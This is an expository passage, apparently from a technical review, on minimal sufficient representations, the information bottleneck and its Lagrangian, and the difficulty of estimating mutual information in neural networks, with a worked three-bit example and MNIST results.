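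Under a rival definition, from *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024), Z is minimal when I(X;Z|Y) = 0, whether or not it is sufficient. This requires p(z|x) = p(z|y) for every input and label that can occur together. In the three-bit example, each input occurs with both labels, so p(z|x) must be the same for all eight inputs. Any Z that is minimal in this sense therefore carries no information about X and is not sufficient. The definition works when the input determines the target, as a clear photograph of a banana determines the shape of the fruit.

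### Low dimension and disentanglement

A minimal representation can have many dimensions. A thousand copies of a are minimal sufficient because they retain only one bit of the input. The single number 4a + 2b + c is not minimal, because it retains all three bits. Achille and Soatto state explicitly that they minimise the information content of a representation, not its dimension.

Other authors use "minimal" to refer to dimension. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) multiplies the input by a matrix B and feeds the result to a network. Its minimal representation dimension is the smallest number of nonzero rows of B that still allows the best approximation of the target. This counts linear features without measuring how many bits each one carries.

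Disentanglement concerns how a representation arranges its information among its components, and it neither implies minimality nor follows from it. Achille and Soatto measure it by total correlation, the divergence between the joint distribution of the components and the product of their marginal distributions. A representation is disentangled when its total correlation is zero. The pair (a, a) is minimal sufficient, but its total correlation is 1 bit. The full input (a, b, c) has zero total correlation but is far from minimal.

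Almudévar and Ortega object that real factors are often dependent. For example, a banana-shaped fruit is probably yellow, so even in the best representation, a component that encodes shape will carry some information about colour. They instead call a representation disentangled if each of its parts is minimal and sufficient for its own factor. Under their definition, disentanglement follows from applying minimality separately to each factor.

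### Invariance to nuisances

The practical appeal of minimality is that it promises to remove nuisances without anyone having to list them. A representation is invariant to a nuisance n when I(Z;n) = 0. Achille and Soatto call a sufficient representation maximally insensitive to n when I(Z;n) is as small as sufficiency allows. They prove that, for any sufficient Z and any nuisance that influences Z only through X,

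I(Z;n) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the information the representation keeps beyond the target. When it is small, the representation can contain little information about any nuisance. The proof takes four steps.

1. Both n and Y reach Z only through X, so I(Z;n,Y) ≤ I(X;Z).
2. By the chain rule, I(Z;n,Y) = I(Z;n) + I(Z;Y|n).
3. Since n is independent of Y, knowing n alone leaves the uncertainty about Y at H(Y), and knowing n in addition to Z cannot raise it above H(Y|Z). Hence I(Z;Y|n) ≥ I(Z;Y).
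4. Sufficiency makes I(Z;Y) equal to I(X;Y). Substituting and rearranging gives the bound.

For the converse, Achille and Soatto need a nuisance that comes close to the bound. When the target is discrete, there is always a nuisance that, together with Y, determines the input completely. For such a nuisance,

I(Z;n) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) − ε, where ε = I(Z;Y|n) − I(X;Y).

The residual ε lies between 0 and H(Y|X), so it is zero when the input determines the label. Achille and Soatto conclude that, among sufficient representations, the minimal ones are exactly those that are maximally insensitive to nuisances. They add that the residual is generally negligible, because H(Y|X) is usually zero or much smaller than I(X;Z).

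The residual is not negligible in the three-bit example. Let F be 1 when the labelling mistake occurs and 0 otherwise, so that a is Y flipped when F = 1. The nuisance n = (F, b, c) is independent of Y, and n and Y together determine X. For Z = a, the bound is 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits. But a is a fair bit whatever the value of n, so I(a;n) = 0 and a is invariant to this nuisance. The residual equals the bound because a determines Y once F is known, which gives ε = 1 − 0.531 = 0.469, the largest value it can have. For (a, b) and X, the information about n is 1 and 2 bits respectively, and the residual is again 0.469.

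The size of the residual depends on which nuisance we choose, however, and the construction in Achille and Soatto's proof gives a different value. It sorts the possible inputs and takes n to be a random number between 0 and 1 that marks a position in the sorted list for the given label. If the inputs with a = 0 come first, they fill the first 90% of the list under label 0 and the first 10% under label 1. Then a is 0 under either label when n is below 0.1, a is 1 under either label when n is above 0.9, and a equals Y in between.

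This n is independent of Y, so it is a nuisance by the definition. But n determines a in a fifth of all cases, and given n, a is uniform in the rest, so I(a;n) = 0.2 bits and the residual is 0.269. No sufficient representation, including the minimal one, can be invariant to this nuisance, because every sufficient representation determines a.

A minimal sufficient code is necessarily invariant to all nuisance variation when the input determines the target. With noisy labels, only the weaker statement about maximal insensitivity holds. *When sufficiency is insufficient* repeats the common claim that the code is necessarily invariant in general.

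For finitely many inputs, that weaker statement has a short proof using the groups S, with no residual. Every sufficient Z determines S, so I(Z;n) ≥ I(S;n) for every nuisance n. If Z is also minimal, it depends on the input only through S, so I(Z;n) ≤ I(S;n). A minimal sufficient representation therefore has the lowest I(Z;n) of any sufficient representation, for every nuisance n.

A sufficient representation Z that is not minimal carries information about at least one nuisance. It retains some detail about which member of a group occurred, and that detail has no bearing on the label. We can describe the detail by a variable that is independent of both S and Y, such as b or c in the three-bit example.

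### When a tiny effect changes the answer

Exact minimality is fragile because it depends on exact equality between label probabilities. Suppose that, in the three-bit example, b = 1 raised the probability that Y = 1 by 0.0001 and b = 0 lowered it by 0.0001. The four combinations of a and b would then have four different probabilities (0.9001, 0.8999, 0.1001 and 0.0999), forming four groups instead of two. A minimal sufficient representation would have to keep b as well as a, which would raise its retained information from 1 bit to 2.

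The predictive value of the extra bit is I(b;Y|a). For a small shift δ around a probability p, it is approximately

δ² / (2 p(1 − p) ln 2) = 10⁻⁸ / (0.18 × 0.693) ≈ 0.00000008 bits.

Retaining one bit of information improves prediction by about 8 × 10⁻⁸ bits. The effect would also be too small to notice in ordinary data. Among inputs with a = 1, about 18 million labelled examples for each value of b would be needed for the difference between 0.9001 and 0.8999 to reach two standard errors.

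The problem remains however small the shift is. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (Banerjee and Griffith, 2015) describes a distance that Shannon defined between two variables, H(U|V) + H(V|U), which is zero when each determines the other. The distance between a and (a, b) is 1 bit, so the minimal representation changes by 1 bit as soon as the shift differs from zero, while the predictive information that b adds shrinks with the square of the shift. The definition of a nuisance has the same weakness. Any nonzero shift means b is no longer exactly independent of Y, so b is no longer a nuisance and the invariance theorem does not apply to it.

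Real inputs are likely to be full of such effects. Two photographs seldom have exactly the same probability of being labelled "dog". If no two do, each photograph forms its own group, and the minimal sufficient representation is a relabelling of the input. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) justifies relaxing the criterion by saying that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for very special distributions, the exponential families.

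That remark is too strong for predicting a label from finitely many inputs, because the groups S always exist. The result behind it concerns parameter estimation. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) states more carefully that, outside exponential families, the dimension of a sufficient statistic grows with the sample size. The coin belongs to an exponential family, so one count is enough for any number of tosses. In prediction, a minimal sufficient representation exists but may be almost as large as the input.

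Shalizi and Crutchfield note that their groups must keep all predictive information, even where losing a little would allow a much simpler description. The information bottleneck allows that loss and penalizes each retained bit.

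## The information bottleneck: trading prediction against compression

The information bottleneck comes from rate-distortion theory, which gives the fewest bits that can describe a signal for a given average error, or distortion, in its reconstruction. The choice of distortion measure determines which features of the signal matter. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, use speech as an example. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, but nobody knows how to write down a distortion measure that captures exactly what a listener needs. Instead of a distortion measure, they proposed choosing a second variable Y, such as the transcript or the speaker's identity, and judging a description of the signal X by how much information it gives about Y.

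### The curve of best trade-offs

For a budget of R bits, the bottleneck problem is

F(R) = max I(Z;Y) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ R,

where the maximum is over all encoders p(z|x), including random ones. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* states it the other way round, as minimising I(X;Z) subject to I(Z;Y) ≥ α. If α equals I(X;Y), the solutions are the minimal sufficient representations, and a lower α relaxes the criterion.

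The graph of F is the information bottleneck curve. It starts at zero and never falls, since a larger budget allows every encoder that a smaller one allows. It is also concave, because we can choose between any two encoders by tossing a coin that is independent of the input and recording the result in Z. The retained and predictive information are then averages of the two encoders' values, so the curve cannot dip below the straight line between any two of its points. *Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck* (2026) notes that the curve reaches its maximum, I(X;Y), exactly at R = H(S), where S is the group of inputs with the same label probabilities. The curve is flat beyond H(S).

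The curve for the three-bit example has an exact formula. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (Armstrong, 2026) proves that replacing X with any sufficient statistic leaves the curve unchanged. The proof averages an encoder over each group of inputs that share a value of the statistic. This keeps I(Z;Y) the same and lowers I(X;Z) by exactly the information Z had about differences within groups. We can therefore ignore b and c and compress only a. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) lists a uniform bit seen through a binary symmetric channel among the few cases where the curve is known exactly. The best encoders flip a with some probability δ.

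| δ | Retained I(X;Z) | Predictive I(Z;Y) | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.604 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.552 |
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.506 | 0.368 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |

The copy of a with 20% flips is not a sufficient representation, but it predicts the label as well as any representation limited to 0.278 bits can. TU Berlin's online course text *The Information Bottleneck* makes a common mistake in saying that the curve reaches its ceiling at R = I(X;Y). This is true only when the label determines the group S. In the table, I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits, but a rate of 0.531 bits gives only 0.320 bits of prediction.

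### The Lagrangian and its sign

The constraint is awkward to handle directly, so most work maximises the Lagrangian

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z).

The objective now subtracts β bits of prediction for each bit that Z retains. The best Z lies where the slope of the curve equals β, because beyond that point another retained bit adds less than β bits of prediction. In the three-bit example, a constant is optimal when β is 0.64 or more. The best encoder flips a with probability 0.054 at β = 0.5 and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at β = 0.1.

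As β shrinks towards zero, Z therefore approaches the minimal sufficient representation. At β = 0, the objective no longer favours compression, so a, (a, b) and the whole input score equally well. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* places ordinary cross-entropy training in this β = 0 case.

A positive β also removes the fragility of exact minimality. In the variant of the three-bit example where b has a tiny effect on the label, b adds only about 8 × 10⁻⁸ bits of predictive information, so a alone scores higher than (a, b) whenever β exceeds that value.

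Sources define β differently. Tishby and colleagues, like Armstrong, minimise I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), so their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, and a larger value means less compression. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* uses their convention for the theory and the opposite one for neural networks. The effect of increasing β therefore depends on the formula being used.

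### The equations of an optimal encoder

The sufficiency gap gives I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y) − E[ D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z) ) ]. Since I(X;Y) is fixed, maximising the Lagrangian is the same as minimising

I(X;Z) + (1/β) E[ D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z) ) ].

The information bottleneck is a rate-distortion problem whose distortion is the divergence between the label probabilities given the input, p(y|x), and those given its code, p(y|z). Tishby and colleagues stress that this divergence follows from the problem and is not an assumption. Ordinary rate-distortion theory fixes the distortions in advance, but here they change with the encoder because p(y|z) does.

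To find the best encoder, hold p(z) and p(y|z) fixed and consider a single input x. It contributes

Σ p(z|x) [ log p(z|x)/p(z) + (1/β) D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z) ) ],

summed over z. Let p\*(z|x) be p(z) exp( −D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z) )/β ), divided by a constant N(x) that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it turns the contribution into D( p(z|x) ‖ p\*(z|x) ) − log N(x). A divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two arguments coincide, so the best choice is p(z|x) = p\*(z|x). An optimal encoder must therefore satisfy three equations at once:

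p(z|x) = p(z) exp( −D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z) )/β ) / N(x)

p(z) = Σ p(x) p(z|x), summed over x

p(y|z) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|z), summed over x

Tishby and colleagues call these equations self-consistent because each side depends on the other. The encoder tends to assign an input to codes that are common and that predict nearly the same labels as the input does. The input enters the first equation only through p(y|x), so at every positive β an optimal encoder gives all members of a group S the same distribution over codes.

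### Running the algorithm

The equations double as an algorithm:

1. Choose how many values Z can take, and start from any encoder p(z|x).
2. Compute p(z) from the encoder.
3. Compute p(y|z), the label probabilities for each code.
4. Recompute p(z|x) from the first equation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the objective stops changing.

In the three-bit example with β = 0.5 and two codes, 0 and 1, suppose the starting encoder depends on both a and b. It outputs 1 with probability 0.9 when a = b = 1, 0.7 when only a is 1, 0.3 when only b is 1, and 0.1 when both are 0.

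The two codes are then equally common. Among inputs with code 1, a is 1 in 80% of cases, so the probability that Y = 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For code 0 it is 0.26. An input with a = 1 has probability 0.9 that Y = 1, so its label distribution diverges by 0.116 bits from that of code 1 and by 1.324 bits from that of code 0. Because the divergences are in bits, the weights use powers of 2 instead of the exponential, which gives 2^(−0.116/0.5) = 0.851 for code 1 and 2^(−1.324/0.5) = 0.160 for code 0. The new probability of code 1 is 0.851/(0.851 + 0.160) = 0.842 whatever b is, so one update has removed the code's dependence on b.

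In the second update, the label probability for code 1 rises to 0.842 × 0.9 + 0.158 × 0.1 = 0.774, and an input with a = 1 receives code 1 with probability 0.877.

| | Chance of the wrong code | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 or 0.3, depending on b | 0.325 | 0.173 | 0.011 |
| After one update | 0.158 | 0.371 | 0.228 | 0.043 |
| After two updates | 0.123 | 0.463 | 0.282 | 0.050 |
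| Limit | 0.054 | 0.696 | 0.407 | 0.059 |

Tishby and colleagues prove that the iterations converge, because no step raises the quantity being minimised and that quantity cannot fall below zero. The proof does not guarantee that they reach the best solution. For example, if the starting encoder ignores the input, every code has the same label probabilities and the update changes nothing. Practitioners therefore try several starting points.

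Bruno and Vaccaro show that this difficulty comes from the problem itself. For every fixed rational β between 0 and 1, finding the optimal value is NP-hard, so no method can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Even approximating the value to within a margin that shrinks slightly faster than one over the number of inputs is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a network contains k mutually connected nodes. They add some nodes and edges, let X be a random edge with a direction, and let Y be one of its two ends. With β = 1/2, the best objective exceeds a known value exactly when the original network contains such a set of nodes. This is a worst-case result, so particular problems, such as the three-bit one, can still be easy.

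The algorithm also needs the full table of p(x,y), because each update sums over every possible input. For black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, the table would have 2⁷⁸⁴ rows. A training set has too little data to estimate it, since almost every photograph occurs once, with one label. Neural versions of the objective avoid the table by optimising bounds on the two information terms.

Jointly Gaussian variables are the main continuous exception. The best Z is a linear projection of X plus Gaussian noise. The projection uses the directions from canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of X and Y that correlate most strongly. A direction with squared correlation ρ² enters the representation once β falls below ρ². The example in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* has four directions, which enter at β = 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.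 The threshold of 0.64 in the three-bit example follows the same pattern, since the correlation between a and Y is 0.8 and 0.8² = 0.64. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) derives a solution, also with a critical β, for stable distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian and many distributions with heavier tails.

### When the input determines the label

The three-bit curve bends smoothly because its labels are noisy. Many classification tasks assign each input exactly one label, so that Y = f(X). A training set in which every photograph appears once also has this form, even when the true labels are noisy. Artemy Kolchinsky, Brendan Tracey and Steven Van Kuyk derive three consequences of Y = f(X) in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*.

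**The Lagrangian finds only a corner.** The data processing inequality gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), and I(Z;Y) can never exceed H(Y). To reach both limits, let Z equal Y with probability α and a blank symbol otherwise. This Z retains αH(Y) bits about the input, and all of them are about the label, because Z depends on X only through Y. Varying α from 0 to 1 gives every point up to H(Y), so the curve is

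F(R) = min{R, H(Y)},

a straight line of slope 1 followed by a flat one. For any β between 0 and 1,

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y).

Both inequalities become equalities only if I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = H(Y), the corner where the lines meet. Every β strictly between 0 and 1 therefore gives the same answer, Z = Y or an equivalent representation. At β = 1 all points on the sloping line are equally optimal, and at β = 0 all points on the flat line are. This is convenient for finding a minimal sufficient representation, since the corner is one and the choice of β hardly matters. However, varying β does not allow further compression in a controlled way.

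**Optimal representations can be uninteresting.** The blank-symbol mixture is optimal at every point of the sloping line, yet it compresses by discarding the input at random. Consider a task with 1,000 equally frequent classes, such as border collie, golden retriever, teapot and coffeepot. Blanking the label half the time retains 4.98 bits, about as much as sorting the classes into 32 sensible groups of similar size. The two representations are equally good under the bottleneck objective, and so is a set of 32 groups that puts border collies with teapots. The deterministic information bottleneck, a variant that replaces I(X;Z) with the entropy H(Z), rules out the random blanks but not the senseless groups. Distinguishing sensible groups from senseless ones requires a measure of similarity between classes, which neither objective contains.

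**Accurate layers cannot trade prediction for compression.** Suppose each layer of a network is computed from the one before, and the network classifies every input correctly. The last hidden layer then determines the label, so its predictive information is H(Y). No layer can have more than this, and earlier layers cannot have less than the last, by the data processing inequality. All layers therefore have the same predictive information, though later ones may retain less about the input. This conflicts with the proposal in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that later layers give up some prediction for compression, which the paper illustrates on a task with noisy labels. If the network makes a few errors, layers can differ in predictive information, but only slightly. With ten equally likely classes and a 1% error rate, Fano's inequality, which bounds the uncertainty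 about a label by the rate of wrong guesses, limits the difference to 0.11 bits out of 3.32.

### The MNIST demonstration and a replacement objective

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk tested these results on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Their network passed each image through a layer of two units with added Gaussian noise and then classified it from the two noisy outputs. They trained it 20 times for each β and kept the run with the best objective value.

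The Lagrangian produced only three kinds of solution. With β = 0 the layer retained about 8 nats, far more than the ln 10 = 2.3 nats needed for the label. With small positive β it moved to the corner, with one tight cluster for each digit. Above β ≈ 0.45 it collapsed to a constant, although the theory predicts this collapse at β = 1. They attribute the difference to practical details of the optimisation, including an imperfect estimate of I(X;Z) and a restricted form of encoder.

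They then replaced the penalty with its square:

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)²

If Z retains r bits, the best r satisfies F′(r) = 2βr. As r grows, F′(r) never increases while 2βr always does, so each β has one solution even where the curve is straight. On the sloping line, F′(r) = 1, so r = 1/(2β). If Y were a noiseless copy of a in the three-bit example, β = 1 would give r = 0.5 bits.

On MNIST the squared penalty gave ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2, which supports the prediction about β. The groupings seemed arbitrary and varied between runs. One run at β = 0.5 had a cluster for 1, a cluster for 7 and a cluster for the other eight digits. That run was not the best solution for its β. The formula gives r = 1 nat, while clusters of eight, one and one digits retain about 0.64 nats, and clusters of six, three and one would have scored higher. The encoder in this experiment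 could not express the blank-symbol mixtures.

Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, prove that any increasing, strictly convex penalty u(I(X;Z)) works as well as the square. The β that selects a given r is F′(r)/u′(r), so when the curve's shape is known, as with noiseless labels, one training run can target a chosen compression level. They also used a steep exponential penalty that pushes solutions towards a target level, and on MNIST it gave roughly the intended 2 bits for a range of β. None of these penalties rules out uninteresting solutions, since the objective still depends on Z only through I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z).

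### Nearly noiseless labels

Adding a little label noise makes the curve strictly concave in the formal sense, since a sufficient condition is that every label has some probability for every input. In practice it changes little. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk measure the distance from a noiseless task by ε, the sum of the absolute differences between the two joint distributions, and require ε ≤ 1/2. With K classes, let

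γ = 3ε log(1/ε) + 5ε log K.

For any β between 0 and 1, the optimal I(X;Z) lies between H(Y) − γ/(1 − β) and H(Y) + γ/β. Suppose one label in a thousand is wrong in a balanced two-class task, so that ε = 0.002 and γ = 0.064 bits. At β = 0.5, the optimum is then within 0.13 bits of the corner, where I(X;Z) = H(Y) = 1 bit. The exact curve for a bit flipped at this rate puts the optimum closer to the corner than these bounds guarantee, and the best representation still retains 0.988 of the 1 bit at β = 0.9. Exploring the rest of the curve would require searching a narrow band of β close to 1.

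In the three-bit example, where one label in ten is wrong, ε is 0.2 and γ is 2.39 bits. The bound then allows any value up to H(Y), and varying β traces out the curve, as the first table shows.

The other two caveats weaken at a similar rate. At every point on the curve, some blank-symbol mixture comes within γ of the best possible prediction. If the network predicts the noiseless label for every input, its layers can differ in predictive information by at most ε log(K/ε), a bound of 0.02 bits in the two-class task.

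## Why mutual information is hard to measure in a neural network

In the three-bit example we could work out I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) by hand because we knew every probability. Real networks pose two problems. In many of them, the retained information I(X;Z) is either infinite or constant, so its exact value does not depend on what the network has learned. Even when the value does depend on the weights, estimating it can take more samples than anyone could collect. Adding noise to the network solves the first problem but not the second.

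### Infinite or constant

Mutual information can be infinite even for a single unit Z = tanh(wX), where X is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and tanh is an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. Tanh is strictly increasing, so if w is not zero, Z determines X exactly. Measuring Z precisely enough to determine the first 10 binary digits of X gives 10 bits of information about X, and determining the first 1,000 digits gives 1,000 bits. Because X has infinitely many digits, the mutual information I(X;Z) is infinite for every nonzero w, even for w = 0.001, where all the outputs lie within a thousandth of each other.

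*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves that if the input distribution has a continuous part, I(X;Z) is infinite in every layer for almost all weights. The theorem covers activation functions with a strictly positive slope, such as tanh and the sigmoid, and functions that stretch or shrink distances only within fixed limits, such as the leaky ReLU. The proof shows that a measure of the data's dimension stays above zero in every layer. Narrowing a layer, even to one unit, therefore does not make I(X;Z) finite.

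Experimenters often avoid the infinity by treating the dataset as the whole distribution, so that X takes each of n inputs with probability 1/n. Then I(X;Z) is at most log n, but it almost always equals log n, because almost every choice of weights, trained or untrained, gives each input a different output. Two inputs x and x′ produce the same output from a tanh unit with weights w only if w·(x − x′) = 0, which confines w to a plane with zero volume. A dataset of 4,096 inputs has about 8.4 million pairs, and the 8.4 million corresponding planes together still have zero volume.

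Since Z identifies the input, the predictive information I(Z;Y) is also constant. It equals I(X;Y) at every layer, so every layer is exactly sufficient on the dataset. For language models, the result of Nikolaou and colleagues likewise implies that the last-token state almost surely retains all H(X) bits of the prompt.

### ReLU, step functions and rounding

A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so it can map different inputs to the same output. Suppose X is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the unit computes max(0, X + b). With b = 0 the outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 3, and the unit retains 1.5 of the 2 bits in X. With b = 1.1 all four outputs differ, and the unit retains all 2 bits. With b = −1.1 only the input 3 gives a nonzero output, and the unit retains 0.811 bits.

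The value now depends on the weights, but it changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it. For example, changing b from 0 to 0.5 leaves the value at 1.5 bits. Step functions, which output only 0 or 1, have the same problem.

For continuous inputs, *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves that every ReLU network has infinitely many input distributions for which the information retained beyond the target, I(X;Z|Y), is finite. These distributions are special because if a unit is active and varies with the input over any region of positive probability, its output varies continuously there and I(X;Z|Y) is infinite.

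Computers store activations with finite precision, which makes I(X;Z) finite in practice. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 for inputs above about 9, so a saturated unit maps different inputs to the same output. But I(X;Z) then depends on the number format, so running the same weights in 16-bit arithmetic could lower it without changing what the network has learned.

### Measuring with bins

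*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* measured information by binning. It divided the range of each tanh unit into 30 equal intervals, which splits a layer's output space into cells, and counted how many inputs fell into each cell. If Bin(Z) is the cell that contains Z, the two estimates are

I(X;Bin(Z)) = H(Bin(Z))

I(Bin(Z);Y) = H(Bin(Z)) − Σ p(y) H(Bin(Z)|Y=y).

The first line holds because the input determines the cell. Bins merge inputs with similar activations, so these estimates do change during training.

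The bins are used only for the measurement, and the network passes on its activations unrounded. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* notes that the binned quantities need not obey the data processing inequality. Suppose a layer outputs 0.1 for one input and 0.2 for another, equally likely input, and the bins are 1 wide. Both outputs fall into the same bin, so the binned information is zero. If the next layer multiplies by 10, the outputs become 1 and 2, which fall into different bins, and the binned information rises to 1 bit.

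Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the binned measurement with different bin widths on the same small tanh network, which has 12 inputs, hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units, and two outputs. The dataset had 4,096 inputs, so the true I(X;Z) was ln 4096 ≈ 8.3 nats in every hidden layer throughout training. Coarse bins gave curves that rose and fell, with shapes that changed with the bin width. These rises and falls were estimation errors, since the true value was constant. At a width of 0.0001, the curves were almost flat at 8.3 nats.

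Adding noise only for the measurement has the same flaw. Suppose X has a standard normal distribution and a layer copies it. After adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, the measured information is ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.01) = 3.33 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.01 it is 6.64 bits. Multiplying the activations by 10 and keeping the noise at 0.1 also gives 6.64 bits, although rescaling does not change what the layer retains.

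### Building the noise into the network

Goldfeld and colleagues made the noise part of the network. Each hidden unit adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its output, and the next layer receives the noisy value during training. I(X;Z) is then finite, changes smoothly with the weights and satisfies the data processing inequality. The noise also blurs activations at one fixed scale, much as equal-width bins do.

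To check that such networks resemble ordinary ones, they trained four-layer convolutional networks on MNIST from eight random starts and counted errors on the 10,000 validation images.

| Training | Errors (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| No noise | 50 ± 4.6 |
| σ = 0.05 | 50 ± 5.0 |
| σ = 0.1 | 51 ± 6.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | 86 ± 9.8 |
| σ = 0.5 | 2,200 ± 520 |
| Dropout of 20% instead of noise | 39 ± 3.9 |

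Training with noise up to 0.1 barely increased the number of errors. The activations pointed in directions similar to those of the noiseless network, though less so in the middle layers. The error counts come from networks with the noise switched off at test time. Training with a little noise therefore finds good weights, but these counts don't measure how accurately the noisy network itself classifies.

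The retained information in a noisy layer is h(Z) minus the average of h(Z|X=x), where h is differential entropy. Goldfeld and colleagues estimate both terms by a method they call sample propagation:

1. Run every input through the network and record the layer's activations just before the layer adds its own noise.
2. Centre a Gaussian with standard deviation σ on each recorded point. The average of these Gaussians approximates the distribution of Z.
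3. Run a single input x through the network many times, with fresh noise in the earlier layers, and build the same kind of mixture from the results. It approximates the distribution of Z given x. Do this for every input.
4. Compute the entropy of each mixture by drawing random points from it and averaging −log of its density. Subtract the average entropy of the mixtures in step 3 from the entropy of the mixture in step 2.

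The method is more efficient than a general-purpose one because it uses the exact shape of the noise and has to learn only where the centres lie. For a layer of d units with outputs between −1 and 1, and with n inputs and n runs for each, the expected error is at most

[ 8cᵈ + d log(1 + 1/σ²) ] / (4√n),

where c does not depend on n or on the input distribution. The number of input dimensions does not appear, but the number of units does, as an exponent.

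This bound requires 4 billion samples to limit the error in Goldfeld and colleagues' plots to about 0.8 nats. They used 4 million because adding more no longer changed the results. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with a thousandth of the samples it rises from 0.8 to about 25 nats. That is three times the largest value that I(X;Z) could take, so the bound gives no assurance that their estimates are accurate.

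The stability of the estimates is only weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges, because repeated estimates can agree and still share the same bias. Goldfeld and colleagues show that when the noise level σ is about 0.1, removing the bias for a layer of d units takes at least about 2^(0.99d) samples in the worst case. That is about 3,800 samples for 12 units and about 10³⁸ for the 128-unit layer in their MNIST network. Estimation is even harder with less noise, so they sometimes used more noise than was best for accuracy.

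### What the binned curves tracked

A network with one tanh unit shows why the information in a noisy layer can rise and then fall. Goldfeld and colleagues gave the unit four inputs, −3, −1 and 1 from one class and 3 from the other, with noise level σ = 0.01. The weight starts at zero, so the four outputs coincide and Z carries no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs spread out, and four distinguishable outputs would carry 2 bits. Further growth pushes the three same-class outputs onto the flat part of the tanh curve, where they merge one after another, and each merger lowers the information. Once all three have merged, 0.811 bits remain. With much larger noise, the three outputs are indistinguishable from the start, so the information only rises as the two classes separate.

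The 12-input network behaved similarly at σ = 0.005. Information in its fifth layer rose until about epoch 28 and dropped from about epoch 80, when points from the same class began to gather in corners of the output space. A penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which limits how far they stretch their inputs, stopped the units from saturating. With the penalty, the points did not cluster and the information did not drop. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it, so the network did not need the drop to classify well.

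Goldfeld and colleagues also computed the binned entropy H(Bin(Z)) for these noisy networks. Its values differed from those of I(X;Z), but the two rose and fell together. Binned entropy falls when points cluster, because they occupy fewer bins. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier binned curves for noiseless networks had tracked the clustering of same-class points.

Binned entropy is a useful measure of clustering only in small layers. In the MNIST network, even with two bins per unit, it stayed near ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats in every layer throughout training, because almost every image had its own combination of bins. Distances between images were more informative. In the fully connected layers, images of the same digit were closer together than images of different digits after one epoch. The convolutional layers separated the digits little better than the raw pixels did.

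### The number of samples grows with dimension

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, give a simple argument for why so much data is needed. Suppose every component of two variables varies over a range of size A, and their joint density has details as small as a. An accurate estimate needs many more than

(A/a)ᴷ

samples, where K is the number of components in both variables together. If A/a is 10 and each variable has one component, this is 100. With five components each, it is 10¹⁰, or ten billion. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the image and a 128-unit layer have 912 components together, and the formula gives 10⁹¹². Abdelaleem and colleagues note that traditional methods, such as those based on bins or nearest neighbours, often break down beyond about ten dimensions.

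Having too few samples can make the estimate far too high, as well as noisy. Suppose we randomly sort two million different photographs into one million pairs and estimate the mutual information by counting. Every photograph occurs once, so each one appears to determine its partner. The estimate is log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9 bits, while the true value is zero.

Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* that every estimator of the entropy of a noisy d-dimensional variable needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, even when the noise distribution is known exactly. One of their constructions places the noiseless points at the corners of a d-dimensional cube. If the noise is small, the entropy depends on how the probability is spread over the 2ᵈ corners, and a sample much smaller than 2ᵈ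 includes no points from most of them. The growth remains exponential even if the noiseless variable has a smooth density, because the noise is equivalent to the sum of two smaller independent noises, and adding the first already makes the density smooth.

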